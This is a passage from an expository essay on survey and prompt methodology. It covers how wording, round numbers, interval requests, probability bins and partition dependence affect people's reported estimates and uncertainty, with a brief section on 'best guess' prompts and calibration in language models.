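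This is unusually clean evidence that wording can change a report without changing the belief, because everyone could see the distribution. The preference for the mode doesn't seem to come from poor arithmetic, since skill with numbers didn't predict people's guesses for the next draw. It also fits the theory of guessing, in which the best guess is the most probable of equally specific answers. However, the experiment compared "guess" only with two technical terms, so it doesn't show whether everyday wordings such as "guess", "estimate", "expect" and "most likely" are interchangeable.

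Even when a question names the statistic, people may not be able to produce it. Peterson and Miller (1964) found that people could report the mode and the median accurately when payments rewarded them for doing so, but had trouble with the mean. This is a problem for anyone who needs estimates that add up, so it may be safer to ask for several probabilities and calculate the mean from them.

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters collects both single predictions and probabilities for inflation and economic growth. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) compared the two and found that even professionals' single predictions don't always agree with their own probabilities. When they disagree, the single prediction tends to be more favourable. Forecasters would produce this pattern if they reported the mode of a belief with a long tail of bad outcomes, as the programmer does when she says "10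 days", or if they liked to sound hopeful.

### What a round or exact number implies

After settling on a value, a respondent still has to choose how to write it. A road sign near Zurich airport gives the distance to a stop sign as 103 metres. Visitors find this comically exact, though nobody would notice a sign that said 100. In *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, the linguist Krifka explains the difference by what the speaker could have said instead.

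Suppose someone reports a count between 1 and 100, and may mean it either exactly or give or take 10%. If she says "thirty-eight", she must mean exactly 38, because "forty" is shorter and would work just as well for a loose count. If she says "forty", she could mean either. But the exact reading covers one number and the loose reading covers 36 to 44, so a listener with no other information should think the loose one more probable.

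Krifka points out that brevity doesn't fully explain why some numbers sound vaguer than others. "Forty-five minutes" is longer than "forty minutes" but sounds vaguer, because three quarters of an hour is a familiar unit. Similarly, "twenty-four hours" sounds vaguer than "twenty-three hours".

Krifka argued from examples, while Zhang and Schwarz (2012) ran experiments in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*. They gave 90 students an announcement about a construction project and asked them to circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The calendar already showed the announced end date, so everyone knew which day it was. The average window was 140 days when the announcement said "1 year", 105 when it said "12 months" and 84 when it said "52 weeks". No version said "365 days", despite the paper's title. In a similar experiment on car repairs, people allowed a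 window of about 25 days around "1 month" and about 20 around "30 days" or "31 days".

If this is an implicature, it should disappear when the listener has no reason to think the speaker chose the unit knowledgeably and in good faith. Zhang and Schwarz tested this with a new car due in "2 years" or "104 weeks". When the date came from the manufacturer's chief research officer, readers expected any delay to last 17.6 months for "2 years" and 9.6 months for "104 weeks". When it came from a rumour on a fan website, the figures were 17.4 and 13.8, which were not reliably different. The contrast between the two sources was only marginally significant for this measure.

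A study of a power cut gave a clearer result, though with only 65 participants. When a trustworthy company promised to restore power within "4 days", people put the chance that it would finish at least a day early at 43%. When it promised "96 hours", they put that chance at 17%. The unit made no difference when the company had a record of falsifying its accounts.

Exact numbers have a similar effect when the unit stays the same. In *The power of precise numbers* (2013), Zhang and Schwarz told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive and asked what the retailer had paid for it. People guessed $8.20 below the price when a retailer was charging $30, but only $4.70 below when it was charging $29.75. When people were told that a computer program had averaged prices from three shops, the guesses were $7.60 and $8.10 below, so the exactness no longer mattered. Nobody had chosen the program's digits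 to communicate anything. People might not treat a chatbot's "29.75" the same way, since a chatbot answers in sentences and can seem much more like a speaker.

Katzir and Ariel (2026), however, found in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp* that people didn't interpret round numbers as approximate, even though they accepted that speakers may use round numbers more loosely than other numbers. Those experiments used counts of things, whereas Zhang and Schwarz mostly used lengths of time, which people may hold to a looser standard. The questions also differed. A reader can take "1 year" to mean exactly one year and still doubt that the builders will finish by then, and a window drawn on a calendar includes that doubt.

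A round number is weak evidence that the person answering is uncertain. Katzir and Ariel describe an earlier experiment in which people who knew exactly when a car accident had happened still rounded the time, more often when talking to a neighbour than in a police statement. An exact number can also mislead. If a form has "days" printed beside the blank, a respondent who is thinking "about a month" has to write "30 days", so the smaller unit doesn't show that she is confident.

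The forum post *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* recommends stating an estimate and its uncertainty separately. Someone whose best guess at the chance of a famine is 12% should say 12%, and add that she would expect her estimate to move by six percentage points if she spent another five hours on it. Rounding to 10% would reduce anything later multiplied by that figure by a sixth, and the reader would still not know how unsure she was. In Grice's terms, the added statement cancels the implication that 12% is well founded. A questioner can invite this kind of answer by asking for the value and the uncertainty separately.

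### "Best guess" in prompts to language models

A widely used prompt from Tian and colleagues (2023) asks a model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The possible answers to most trivia questions, such as Paris and Lyon, have no mean or median. Numerical answers do, but the word in the prompt may matter less than how the software picks tokens. If it always picks the most probable token and the answer is a single token, the model will write the mode of its possible replies, whether the prompt says "estimate", "best guess" or "most likely". The wording can still change which reply is most probable.

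"Best guess" might also affect how willing a model is to answer and how confident it says it is. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on four sets of questions, using Tian's style of prompt, a plain question, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt with worked examples. The style affected calibration, and worked examples helped most often, chiefly when a separate small model supplied the confidence. But these prompts differ in much more than the phrase "best guess", so the comparison can't show whether that phrase changes accuracy, refusals or confidence relative to "answer" or "estimate".

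Refusals could make such an effect easy to misread. Suppose a model asked for "the answer" to 100 questions declines 20 and gets 60 of the other 80 right, for an accuracy of 75%. Asked for its "best guess", it gives the same 80 answers and also attempts the other 20, getting four right, so its accuracy falls to 64%. If it writes "80%" beside every answer in both cases, its expected calibration error rises from 0.05 to 0.16. The phrase would seem to have made the model more overconfident, when it had only led the model to attempt the hard questions it had skipped before.

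## Asking people for a range

A best guess doesn't show how far off it might be, so someone who has to plan for error also needs a range. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) describes a leading US manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales to plan the capacity of a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't keep up with demand.

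The writer of a question that asks for a range has to decide whether to specify a probability, whether to ask for both limits at once, whether to ask for a best guess too, and whether to ask afterwards how sure the respondent is.

### Whether to name a level

Most researchers ask for a range at a high confidence level, such as 90% or 95%, but the level has little effect on the ranges participants give. In Yaniv and Foster's three studies, 95% ranges were about as wide as casual ranges and best guesses with a plus-or-minus error. The true answer fell inside 43% of the 95% ranges, 55% of the casual ones and 45% of the plus-or-minus ones.

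The 55% overstates the casual group's accuracy. Those students marked their answers on printed scales with divisions such as centuries, decades or single years. The coarsest scale had only one interval, covering the whole range, so anyone who marked it was bound to be right. Without those answers, the hit rate drops to 46%, about the same as in the other two groups.

The students used fine scales when they knew a lot and coarse ones when they knew little, and their intervals contained the answer about half the time in both cases. If they had ignored how much they knew, their coarse intervals would have contained the answer far more often than their fine ones. Yaniv and Foster calculated that students who always used the second-coarsest scale would have had a hit rate of 67%, and students who always used the finest would have had 5%. The actual hit rates on those two scales were 51% and 56%.

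That looks like a habit of speaking to a certain standard, and asking for 95% certainty hardly changed it. The 95% group was the furthest from a 95% hit rate. Its ranges needed to be about 17 times wider to reach that rate, compared with 15 times in the plus-or-minus group and 9 times in the casual group, whose scales contained some information about the plausible answers. These were separate studies, though, so small differences between the groups mean little.

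A reader who knows about the habit can correct for it. In the casual study, 80% of the true answers were no further from the middle of the range than one and a half times its width. So if someone says that an event happened in the 1920s, a rough 80% range is 1910 to 1940.

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, ran five experiments and also found that people gave ranges of about the same width over a broad span of confidence levels, whether the instructions gave the level as a number or in words. They then asked participants to assess the ranges they had given. As Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) explain in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, a participant might give a 90% range for the population of Spain and later estimate how often such ranges would contain the true value. The estimate could be 50% or less, and the ranges contained the true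 value even less often than participants estimated.

Someone who gives a "90%" range and then says it has a 50% chance of containing the answer hasn't given a range she is 90% sure of. The pragmatic account and naive sampling can both explain this 40-point gap. But the pragmatic account doesn't explain why the ranges contained the answer less than 50% of the time, so that part of the error seems to be in what people believe.

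In the blog post *The Case for Overconfidence Is Overstated*, Dorst and Mandelkern cite a study in which people's 99% ranges did not differ significantly in width from their 75% ranges. If a person's beliefs follow a bell curve, her 99% range should be more than twice as wide as her 75% range. For both ranges to match her beliefs and be equally wide, she would have to place 24% of her probability at the very edges.

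Dorst and Mandelkern's explanation is that people hear an unfamiliar phrase like "90% confidence interval" as one more way of asking for a guess, like the everyday questions "Who's likely to win?" and "What should we expect?" People therefore give the range that best balances accuracy and informativeness, whatever percentage the researcher named.

If that is right, people should look overconfident only when the requested confidence level is high, because at a low enough level the same range would be too wide. Budescu and Du (2007) found that participants' 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right, and their 50% ranges were too wide. Moore also told Dorst about unpublished results in which people's 20% ranges were too wide.

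In Block and Harper's *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), students' 50% ranges for things they had seen, such as the height of a soft-drink can, contained the truth about half the time. For things outside their experience, such as the area of Singapore, the ranges contained it between 29% and 35% of the time. Other participants later gave 90% ranges for unfamiliar quantities, and these contained the truth about 35% of the time. Asking for 90% instead of 50% made no visible difference, as Dorst and Mandelkern would expect, but the students were overconfident about unfamiliar things even at 50%. A strong enough wish to be informative could produce that overconfidence, and so could small samples of remembered examples. Hansson and colleagues' participants did widen their ranges somewhat when asked for a higher level, so people don't ignore the level entirely.

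Telling people to be less confident helps a little. Alpert and Raiffa, who first reported their experiment in 1969, gave participants feedback on their overconfidence and then pleaded with them: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (A fractile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it.) The share of 50% ranges that contained the true value rose from 33% to 43%. A warning from Block and Harper raised it from 29% to 38% for unfamiliar quantities. Participants were still overconfident when McKenzie and colleagues told them to expect about four misses in forty questions.

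These instructions leave little doubt about what the researcher wants, so any preference for informative answers must be a habit that persists despite them. Yaniv and Foster cite some independent evidence for such a habit from Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), who described a person and asked participants to predict, for example, his university department. Participants often chose a narrower category, such as physics, over the broader one containing it, such as natural sciences, even in a study where the broader answer would have earned them more money on average. But a habit that persists despite instructions is hard to distinguish from an inability to judge how wide a range should be.

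Asking people for values to exclude seems to work better. Teigen and Jørgensen got wider ranges when they asked for "improbable" upper and lower values instead of a range that would include the answer. The theory of good guesses predicts this, as it does for separate limits. But people may also reserve "improbable" for values more extreme than the 5% or 10% tails that researchers have in mind. In that case, the word's ordinary meaning would widen the range without any implicature.

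The questioner can also ask for a range without specifying a confidence level. Teigen and Jørgensen found less overconfidence when participants gave ranges this way, but nobody can tell how much to trust such a range. In *Self-selected interval judgments compared to point judgments*, 31 people judged the weights of boxes 45 times each and made their ranges as wide as they liked. On average, the ranges contained the true weight only 21% of the time. The boxes varied in size, and a large box feels lighter than a small one of the same weight, so this average can't be applied to ordinary questions. The differences between people are more informative, because individual hit rates ran from 0% to 76% and were much higher for people who gave wider ranges.

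When the question names a confidence level, a moderate one also helps whoever reads the answer. Rinne and Mazzocco told students, for example, that a town had an average annual rainfall of 30 inches and a 95% chance that any year's total would be within 12 inches of that. The students then estimated the chance that the next year's total would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. In other trials they saw 90%, 75% or 60% ranges based on the same amount of variability, so the right answers were always about 38%, 68% and 86%. Students more often imagined a distribution that was too spread out or too flat when the level was high. So when the level is high, respondents make the range too narrow, and readers take even a correct range to mean more uncertainty than it does.

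*Health Opportunity Costs* asked clinicians and policy experts for 80% ranges because people tend to be less overconfident at that level. The researchers accepted that the ranges might still be too narrow, because the experts had little time for a longer procedure.

### One question or two

The respondent in the Darwin example should give 1800 and 1840 whether she is asked for one 80% range (an interval question) or for each limit separately, with 90% certainty. Soll and Klayman compared the two versions in 2004 with 32 people and 50 questions. The ranges contained the true answer 39% of the time with the interval question and 57% of the time with separate limits, when both rates should have been 80%. If people's beliefs were bell-shaped and otherwise well calibrated, these hit rates would mean that their ranges were 40% and 62% as wide as they should have been. For Darwin, that would be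 about 16 and 25 years instead of 40.

Afterwards, the participants guessed how many of their 50 ranges contained the truth. On average they guessed 31, but the actual number was 24. Well-calibrated 80% ranges would have contained the truth 40 times, so the participants fell 16 short and had expected to fall nine short. Dorst and Mandelkern report a similar result from a study in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated that about six were right.

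The pragmatic account predicts those nine if people knowingly gave up some accuracy to say something useful, but it doesn't explain the other seven. The split is only approximate, because asking for a count at the end is different from asking for confidence in each range, and people may feel less sure looking back over 50 hard questions than they did while answering them. Sampling models, including the one in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, also predict that people will be less overconfident when they judge ranges than when they produce them.

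The 18 points gained by asking two questions could have come from wider ranges or from ranges closer to the truth. McKenzie and colleagues show why the hit rate alone can't be used to distinguish the two. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals about both the university and the technology industry. On its own subject, each group gave ranges that were narrower but centred closer to the truth. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so knowing more about a subject made almost no difference to the hit rate.

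Asking for each limit separately seems to make ranges both wider and more accurate. Teigen and Jørgensen found that separate "more than" and "less than" questions produced wider ranges, which the theory of good guesses predicts. But Soll and Klayman also found that the middle of the range was closer to the truth, which the pragmatic account can't explain. A respondent who trims "1800 to 1840" to "1810 to 1830" to be useful leaves the middle at 1820, 11 years after Darwin's birth in 1809. To move it closer to 1809, she has to think of something new. If she is asked only for the latest year in which Darwin could have been born, she might remember that he joined the *Beagle* in 1831 after finishing university, and answer "1815". Remembering this changes her belief as well as her report, and with a lower limit of 1800, the middle of her range is now 1807.5.

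Soll and Klayman suggest that two questions lead people to search their memories twice. In Teigen and Jørgensen's fifth experiment, one group gave a whole range, a second gave only a lower limit, and a third gave only an upper limit. The limits from the second and third groups were further apart than those from the first, although nobody in those two groups had to search for both. So the widening doesn't require a second search by the same person. Thinking about one end might bring to mind facts that bear on that end, or people might feel less pressure to be exact when they give a single limit.

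A second attempt isn't enough to fix the problem either. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, people set 90% limits for the same quantities twice. The researchers had people in different conditions approach the task differently, for example by considering how they might be wrong. The average hit rate in each condition was between 30% and 34% on the first attempt and between 30% and 35% on the second.

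### Whether to ask for a best guess as well

Block and Harper tested the anchoring explanation in five experiments by varying whether people had a best guess before they gave a range. For unfamiliar quantities, the average hit rates were as follows.

| Before giving the range, people... | 50% ranges | 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Had no instructions about a guess | 35% | 35% |
| Made a guess but kept it in mind | not tested | 35% |
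| Wrote down their own guess | 45% | 43% |
| Saw someone else's guess | 30% | 33% |

People did better when they wrote down a guess before giving a range, the opposite of what anchoring predicts. A guess they only kept in mind made no difference. In the experiments with 90% ranges, the improvement came from wider ranges, since their middles were no closer to the truth.

Block and Harper suspected that people realized how little they knew when they saw their own guess on paper. In the last experiment, some participants used a scale from 1 to 10 to rate their ability to estimate each quantity before giving a range. The average rating was 3.5 among people who had just written down a guess, 4.3 among those who hadn't made one, and 5.1 among those who had seen someone else's.

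The pragmatic account suggests another reading. A respondent who has written "1820" has already told the questioner something exact, so she can use the range to show how unsure she is. If she keeps her guess to herself, she still has to make the range informative, because the questioner has nothing else from her. This reading fits the table well, including the difference between written and unwritten guesses.

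Writing down a best guess may not reliably improve people's ranges. Yaniv and Foster's plus-or-minus group also wrote down its best guesses, and its hit rate was barely above that of the group that gave only 95% ranges. In later experiments, Soll and Klayman added a question about the median. In the third, they varied whether people gave the median before, between or after the two limits, and the hit rate didn't depend on the order. If writing down a guess was what helped, the people who gave the median last should have done worse, because they set their limits before writing one.

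### Whether to ask for confidence afterwards

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) developed a four-step method in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess. She then says how confident she is that her range contains the true value, rather than being given a confidence level in advance.

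Because experts report different levels of confidence, a researcher who wants to compare their ranges has to convert them to a common level. One formula stretches or shrinks both sides of the range in proportion:

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S / C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S / C

Here B is the best guess, L and U are the original limits, C is the respondent's confidence and S is the confidence level the researcher wants. Suppose a respondent says Darwin was born between 1805 and 1835, with a best guess of 1820 and 60% confidence. For an 80% range, the researcher multiplies the 15 years on each side by 80/60 to get 20 years, which gives a range of 1800 to 1840.

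The formula is an approximation. If her belief follows a bell curve, raising the confidence level from 60% to 80% requires widening the range by about half, not a third, so the range should run from 1797 to 1843. When stated confidence is below the target, the formula therefore makes such a respondent look slightly more overconfident than she is.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried the method in three studies with 79 experts, who predicted rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, an average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

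This is far better than the 39% that Soll and Klayman got from an interval question, but they used different people and questions. The second and third studies allow a fairer comparison because they also tested a three-point method, in which experts gave the same two limits and best guess but the researchers set the confidence level. The four-step method did better by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or close to zero.

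The pragmatic account explains why letting experts state their own confidence might help. An expert can make her range as narrow as she thinks useful and then say that it has only a 60% chance of being right. The account does not explain the remaining 12 points of overconfidence, which may come from beliefs that are too narrow or from the difficulty of putting a number on a belief.

The steps begin with the extremes because people may then consider a wider range of evidence, and they can't anchor on a best guess they haven't yet given. In 2020, researchers tested the effect of this order in three online experiments with Canadians and Americans. Every answer was a percentage, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Some participants gave their best guess before the limits and the confidence rating, and others gave it last.

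The order made no significant difference to the ranges in any of the experiments. Average widths were between 39 and 44 percentage points, and the hit rates after conversion to 80% ranges were between 60% and 68%. These results support neither anchoring nor Block and Harper's finding that a written guess improves the range. The instructions told everyone that a best guess was coming, so people who gave it last may already have had one in mind when they gave their range. But in Block and Harper's experiments, a guess that people kept in mind without writing it down didn't improve the range.

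The best guesses themselves were slightly more accurate when people gave them last. The average error was about 20 percentage points, compared with about 22 when the guess came first, and the combined effect was 0.29 standard deviations. However, only one of nine separate comparisons was statistically significant. The researchers recruited 1,312 people but analysed the answers of only 550, after excluding, among others, people who failed attention checks and people who often gave limits that didn't contain their own best guess. Asking for limits is a slow way to improve a best guess, but a questioner who needs the limits anyway can ask for the guess last with no disadvantage.

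## Asking people to spread probability over listed outcomes

A questioner can list the possible outcomes and ask the respondent to divide 100 points among them according to how likely she thinks each one is. When the outcomes are ranges of numbers, researchers call them bins. No other common question comes as close to asking for her subjective distribution. If she gave only a single range, the questioner wouldn't know which values inside it she thinks most likely, or how likely she thinks the values outside it are.

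The respondent who puts Darwin's birth around 1820 might fill in six bins like this:

| Years | Points | Middle of the bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 to 1780 | 0 | 1770 |
| 1780 to 1800 | 10 | 1790 |
| 1800 to 1820 | 40 | 1810 |
| 1820 to 1840 | 40 | 1830 |
| 1840 to 1860 | 10 | 1850 |
| 1860 to 1880 | 0 | 1870 |

The simplest analysis treats all the points in a bin as if they were at its middle. If pᵢ is the share of points in bin i and mᵢ is its middle, then

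mean = Σ pᵢ × mᵢ

spread = √( Σ pᵢ × (mᵢ − mean)² )

Her mean is 0.10 × 1790 + 0.40 × 1810 + 0.40 × 1830 + 0.10 × 1850, or 1820. Her spread is the square root of 260, or 16.1 years, close to the 15.6 years of the bell curve she had in mind. The analyst can also work out a range at any level without asking her for one. For example, the two middle bins hold 80 points, so her 80% range is 1800 to 1840.

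### Subjective Probability Interval Estimates

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, produced better ranges with a method they call Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. Respondents divide 100 points among bins that cover every possible value. To get a 90% range, the researchers start with the bin that has the most points and add neighbouring bins until the total reaches 90, taking only part of the last bin if necessary.

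They compared the hit rates of these ranges with those of ordinary 90% ranges in three experiments:

| What people estimated | Ordinary 90% range | 90% range from bins |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington, DC, a month later | 29% | 74% |
| Year in which a US president was first elected | 54% | 77% |

The bins did better every time, though only the Pittsburgh ranges came close to a 90% hit rate. The 103 people in the Pittsburgh experiment also answered a separate-limits question, and their hit rate on it was again 74%.

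The temperature results depend on very few true values, because everyone in each experiment predicted one city's weather over a few days. If people expected a milder month than Washington had, most of their narrow ranges would have missed for the same reason. Only 24 people gave ordinary ranges for Washington, and seven of them were right.

The experiment on presidents gives stronger evidence. Its 334 participants estimated the years of 16 elections, all of which they knew fell between 1900 and 1999. For eight elections they gave ordinary ranges, and for the other eight they divided points among ten decade-long bins. The ranges from bins averaged 36 years, while the ordinary ranges averaged 18. In all three experiments, the middles of the ranges from bins were no closer to the truth than those of the ordinary ranges, so the bins helped by making the ranges wider.

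Haran and colleagues think that the list makes people consider extreme values they would otherwise overlook. If so, filling in the bins should change what people believe, and the researchers found some evidence that it does. After filling in bins for eight presidents, people gave ordinary ranges for the rest that averaged 21 years wide, compared with 16 years for people who started with ordinary ranges.

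### Whether filling in bins makes people less sure

The ranges may also be wider because respondents who see ten empty boxes put a few points in most of them, even if they think some of the outcomes are impossible, because the task seems to require it. Their 90% ranges would then be wider, but they would be as sure of their best guesses as before. Hu and Simmons (2022) tried to rule this out in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* by measuring everyone's confidence in the same way.

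Participants predicted, for example, how many points a football team would score. In a typical study, some then spread probability over bins of possible scores, some gave a 90% range, and some did neither. Everyone then rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 9 and gave the probability that it was within five points of the actual score. In one study, they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on their prediction.

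In ten preregistered studies, Hu and Simmons found that filling in bins usually made people slightly more confident and sometimes made no difference. They had expected it to make people less confident. In the study with the bet, football fans who filled in bins rated their chance of being within five points about four percentage points higher than fans who did neither task. Fans were already far too confident, giving an average probability of 60% when they were right 38% of the time. The effect on betting was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

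Whether people made the prediction before or after filling in the bins made little difference. In another study, 1,816 people estimated what share of respondents preferred one thing to another, such as Thanksgiving to Christmas. Filling in bins raised the stated probability by four or five points in either order, but the predictions were no more accurate.

The increase in confidence seems to come from assigning the points. In two studies of basketball scores, some participants only ticked the bins that might contain the answer, and their confidence did not change significantly. Those who divided points among the bins became about five percentage points more confident, whether or not they had ticked the possible bins first. Most people put more than half their points in the three bins nearest their prediction. Hu and Simmons suggest that seeing so many points near their prediction convinces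 people that it was right.

Hu and Simmons also found that ranges from bins were wider than ordinary ones in most of the studies where they could check. These results are compatible because a 90% range depends on the outer parts of a distribution, while confidence in a best guess depends on its centre. Suppose someone whose best guess is 55% gives a 40% chance to the bin from 50% to 60%, 25% to the bin on each side, and 5% to the next bin out on each side. Her 90% range is 30 points wide. If she changes these figures to 50%, 15% and 10%, she becomes surer that the answer is between 50% and 60%, but her 90% range grows to 40 points.

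It is unclear whether a respondent who puts points in the outer bins thinks those outcomes are possible. When people were asked to tick the possible bins first, more than 60% then put points in bins they had not ticked. Hu and Simmons interpret this as a sign that people felt obliged to fill bins. But people may have ticked only the outcomes they considered serious possibilities, or come to see more outcomes as possible while dividing the points.

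The pragmatic account could also reconcile the two papers. If people narrow an ordinary 90% range to make it useful, they have no similar reason to narrow their answers when filling in bins, because giving a bin 10 points is no more informative than giving it 5. The range from bins would then be wider even if their beliefs hadn't changed, and we wouldn't expect filling in bins to lower their confidence in a best guess. The account doesn't explain why confidence rose, or why people were so overconfident to begin with. It also doesn't explain why filling in bins would affect later ordinary ranges, an effect Hu and Simmons could not replicate in what they describe as a cleaner test.

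Using bins is therefore a reasonable way to get a range that contains the truth more often, but it does little to make an overconfident forecaster doubt her forecast. Hu and Simmons tested only online participants, so experts might respond differently.

### Why the list is a hint

People who estimated their television viewing treated the answer boxes as information about typical viewers. A list of outcomes can influence probability estimates in a similar way. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen show that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each listed outcome, so their answers depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. They call this partition dependence and propose that people start with equal probabilities, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject,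 but experts in decision analysis showed it too.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the answer as a weighted mixture of the respondent's actual support for an outcome and a prior belief in equal shares. A simple version is

reported share = (1 − w) × belief + w / n

Here n is the number of bins and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. If the Darwin respondent has a w of 0.25, she writes about 4, 12, 34, 34, 12 and 4 instead of 0, 10, 40, 40, 10 and 0. Her belief is the same, but she looks much less sure, because the spread rises from 16 to 22 years and the 80% range computed from her answer runs from 1790 to 1850 instead of 1800 to 1840.

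The questioner can also change the respondent's answer by dividing the list differently. The respondent thinks there is a 10% chance that Darwin was born before 1800, but she reports 16% when two of the six bins cover those years. If the questioner split those years into six bins and kept the other four, the respondent would report 22.5%.

People can also divide up the possibilities in their heads. Someone judging how likely Sunday is to be the hottest day of next week may think of seven days and start from one in seven, or think only of "Sunday" and "not Sunday" and start from one half. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of earlier work on such questions, supports partition dependence but finds that it varies with context more than expected.

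A tendency to spread points evenly could explain some of the improvement from SPIES. Someone who spreads her points evenly over ten decades gets a 90-year range, which will be right about 90% of the time. But a few people doing this can't explain the whole result. Suppose a quarter of the answers about presidents were like that and the rest matched the ordinary ranges. The average width would be 36 years, as in the experiment, but the hit rate would be about 63%, not the 77% observed. It would reach 77% only if the people who spread their points evenly were people whose ordinary ranges were always wrong. More likely, many people widened their ranges moderately.

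In the Washington experiment, Haran and colleagues used lists that covered either 100 or 200 degrees Fahrenheit in either 10 or 20 bins, plus an open-ended bin at each end. People with 20 bins put points in 6.4 of them on average, and people with 10 bins used 4.2. People need nearly twice as many bins to express the same belief when the bins are half as wide, so they hadn't adjusted enough, and as a result wider bins produced wider ranges.

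With bins of 10 degrees, extending the list from 100 degrees to 200 did not widen the ranges, which averaged 33 degrees in both cases. If people were always drawn towards giving each bin an equal share, they would have put more points in the remote bins of the longer list. But most Americans know that Washington does not reach −50°F, and people can ignore bins they know to be absurd. Each list also had only about 23 respondents, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

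Central banks care a great deal about how much inflation consumers expect. The New York Federal Reserve's consumer survey asks people to divide 100% among ten bins, five for inflation and five for deflation (falling prices), with boundaries at 0%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 12% in each direction. Gorodnichenko and Coibion argue in *What's happening with inflation expectations?* (2025) that these bins produce misleadingly low expectations because they are centred on zero and don't move when inflation rises.

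Partition dependence would have this effect because equal shares on such a list imply an average of zero. If w is 0.2, someone who expects 2% inflation reports 1.6%, and someone who expects 10% reports 8%. The error grows as expected inflation rises, which is when a central bank most needs an accurate answer.

The University of Michigan's survey, which asks for a single number, shows much higher inflation expectations than the New York Fed's. Gorodnichenko and Coibion can make the New York results match Michigan's, at about 5% to 6% for the coming year, by using people's single predictions instead of their bins, averages instead of medians, and only first-time respondents. Because all three changes affect the result, the match doesn't show how much of the gap was due to the bins.

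Pavlova (2024), in *Framing Effects in Consumer Expectations Surveys*, used a randomized experiment to isolate the effect of the answer format. In September 2020, about 4,000 people in an online survey by Germany's central bank answered a question about the next twelve months. Half spread probability over ten bins like New York's, and the other half gave a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. Within each half, some people answered a question about "the inflation rate" and others answered one about "prices in general".

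For the people without bins, Pavlova treated the three values as the corners of a triangular distribution. With minimum a, most likely value c and maximum b, the mean is (a + b + c) / 3 and the variance is

(a² + b² + c² − ab − ac − bc) / 18

Someone who answers 1%, 3% and 6% has a mean of 3.3% and a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage point. The averages across respondents were:

| Format and measure | "Inflation rate" | "Prices in general" |
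|---|---|---|
| Ten bins: expected change | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Ten bins: standard deviation | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Three values: expected change | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Three values: standard deviation | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |

With the inflation wording, replacing the bins with three values roughly doubled expected inflation and halved the apparent uncertainty. The average probability of deflation fell from 20% to 2%. In an experiment by Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), cited by Pavlova, people gave a range of inflation rates more probability when it was divided into more bins. Half of the German bins covered deflation, so the choice of bins could partly explain the 20% average.

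But 2% may be too low. German inflation had been 0.8%, 0.0% and −0.1% in the three previous months, so deflation was plausible. A minimum and a maximum also form a range, and people tend to make their ranges too narrow. Someone who says "1% to 6%" may think that other values are unlikely but possible, yet the triangle gives them no probability. Pavlova suspects that the bins make people look more uncertain than they are, but asking for three values could just as easily have the opposite effect.

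Respondents had already given a single prediction. With the inflation wording, these predictions averaged 3.4%, which is higher than the average from the bins and lower than the average from the three values. In every group, at least a quarter of respondents had given a single prediction outside the middle 90% of the distribution Pavlova later computed for them.

The analyst also has to decide where the last bin ends. Pavlova let "12% or higher" run to 38%, as New York's researchers do. If the analyst used the middle of that bin, as in the Darwin example, points there would count as 25%, or as 14% if the bin ended at 16%. For someone who put ten points in the bin, this choice changes the mean by 1.1 percentage points. Between 19% and 27% of the people given bins used at least one of the two outermost ones. The bins were easier to answer, though. About 7% of people skipped them, compared with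 13% who skipped the question asking for three values when it used the inflation wording and 10% when it used "prices in general".

### How naming the subject changes the answers

Economists often report how spread out the answers to an inflation survey are, which measures how much respondents disagree rather than how uncertain each one is. Two respondents disagree widely without being uncertain if one is sure of 2% inflation and the other is sure of 8%. They can also agree completely while both being very uncertain, as when each gives equal probability to everything from 0% to 10%. Measuring individual uncertainty requires asking each person for a range or a distribution instead of a single prediction.

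Averaging everyone's bins mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. The variance of the combined distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If two people expect 2% and 8%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the combined variance is 1 + 9, or 10, and the standard deviation is about 3.2 points. A reader who sees only the combined chart could overestimate the typical respondent's standard deviation by a factor of about three.

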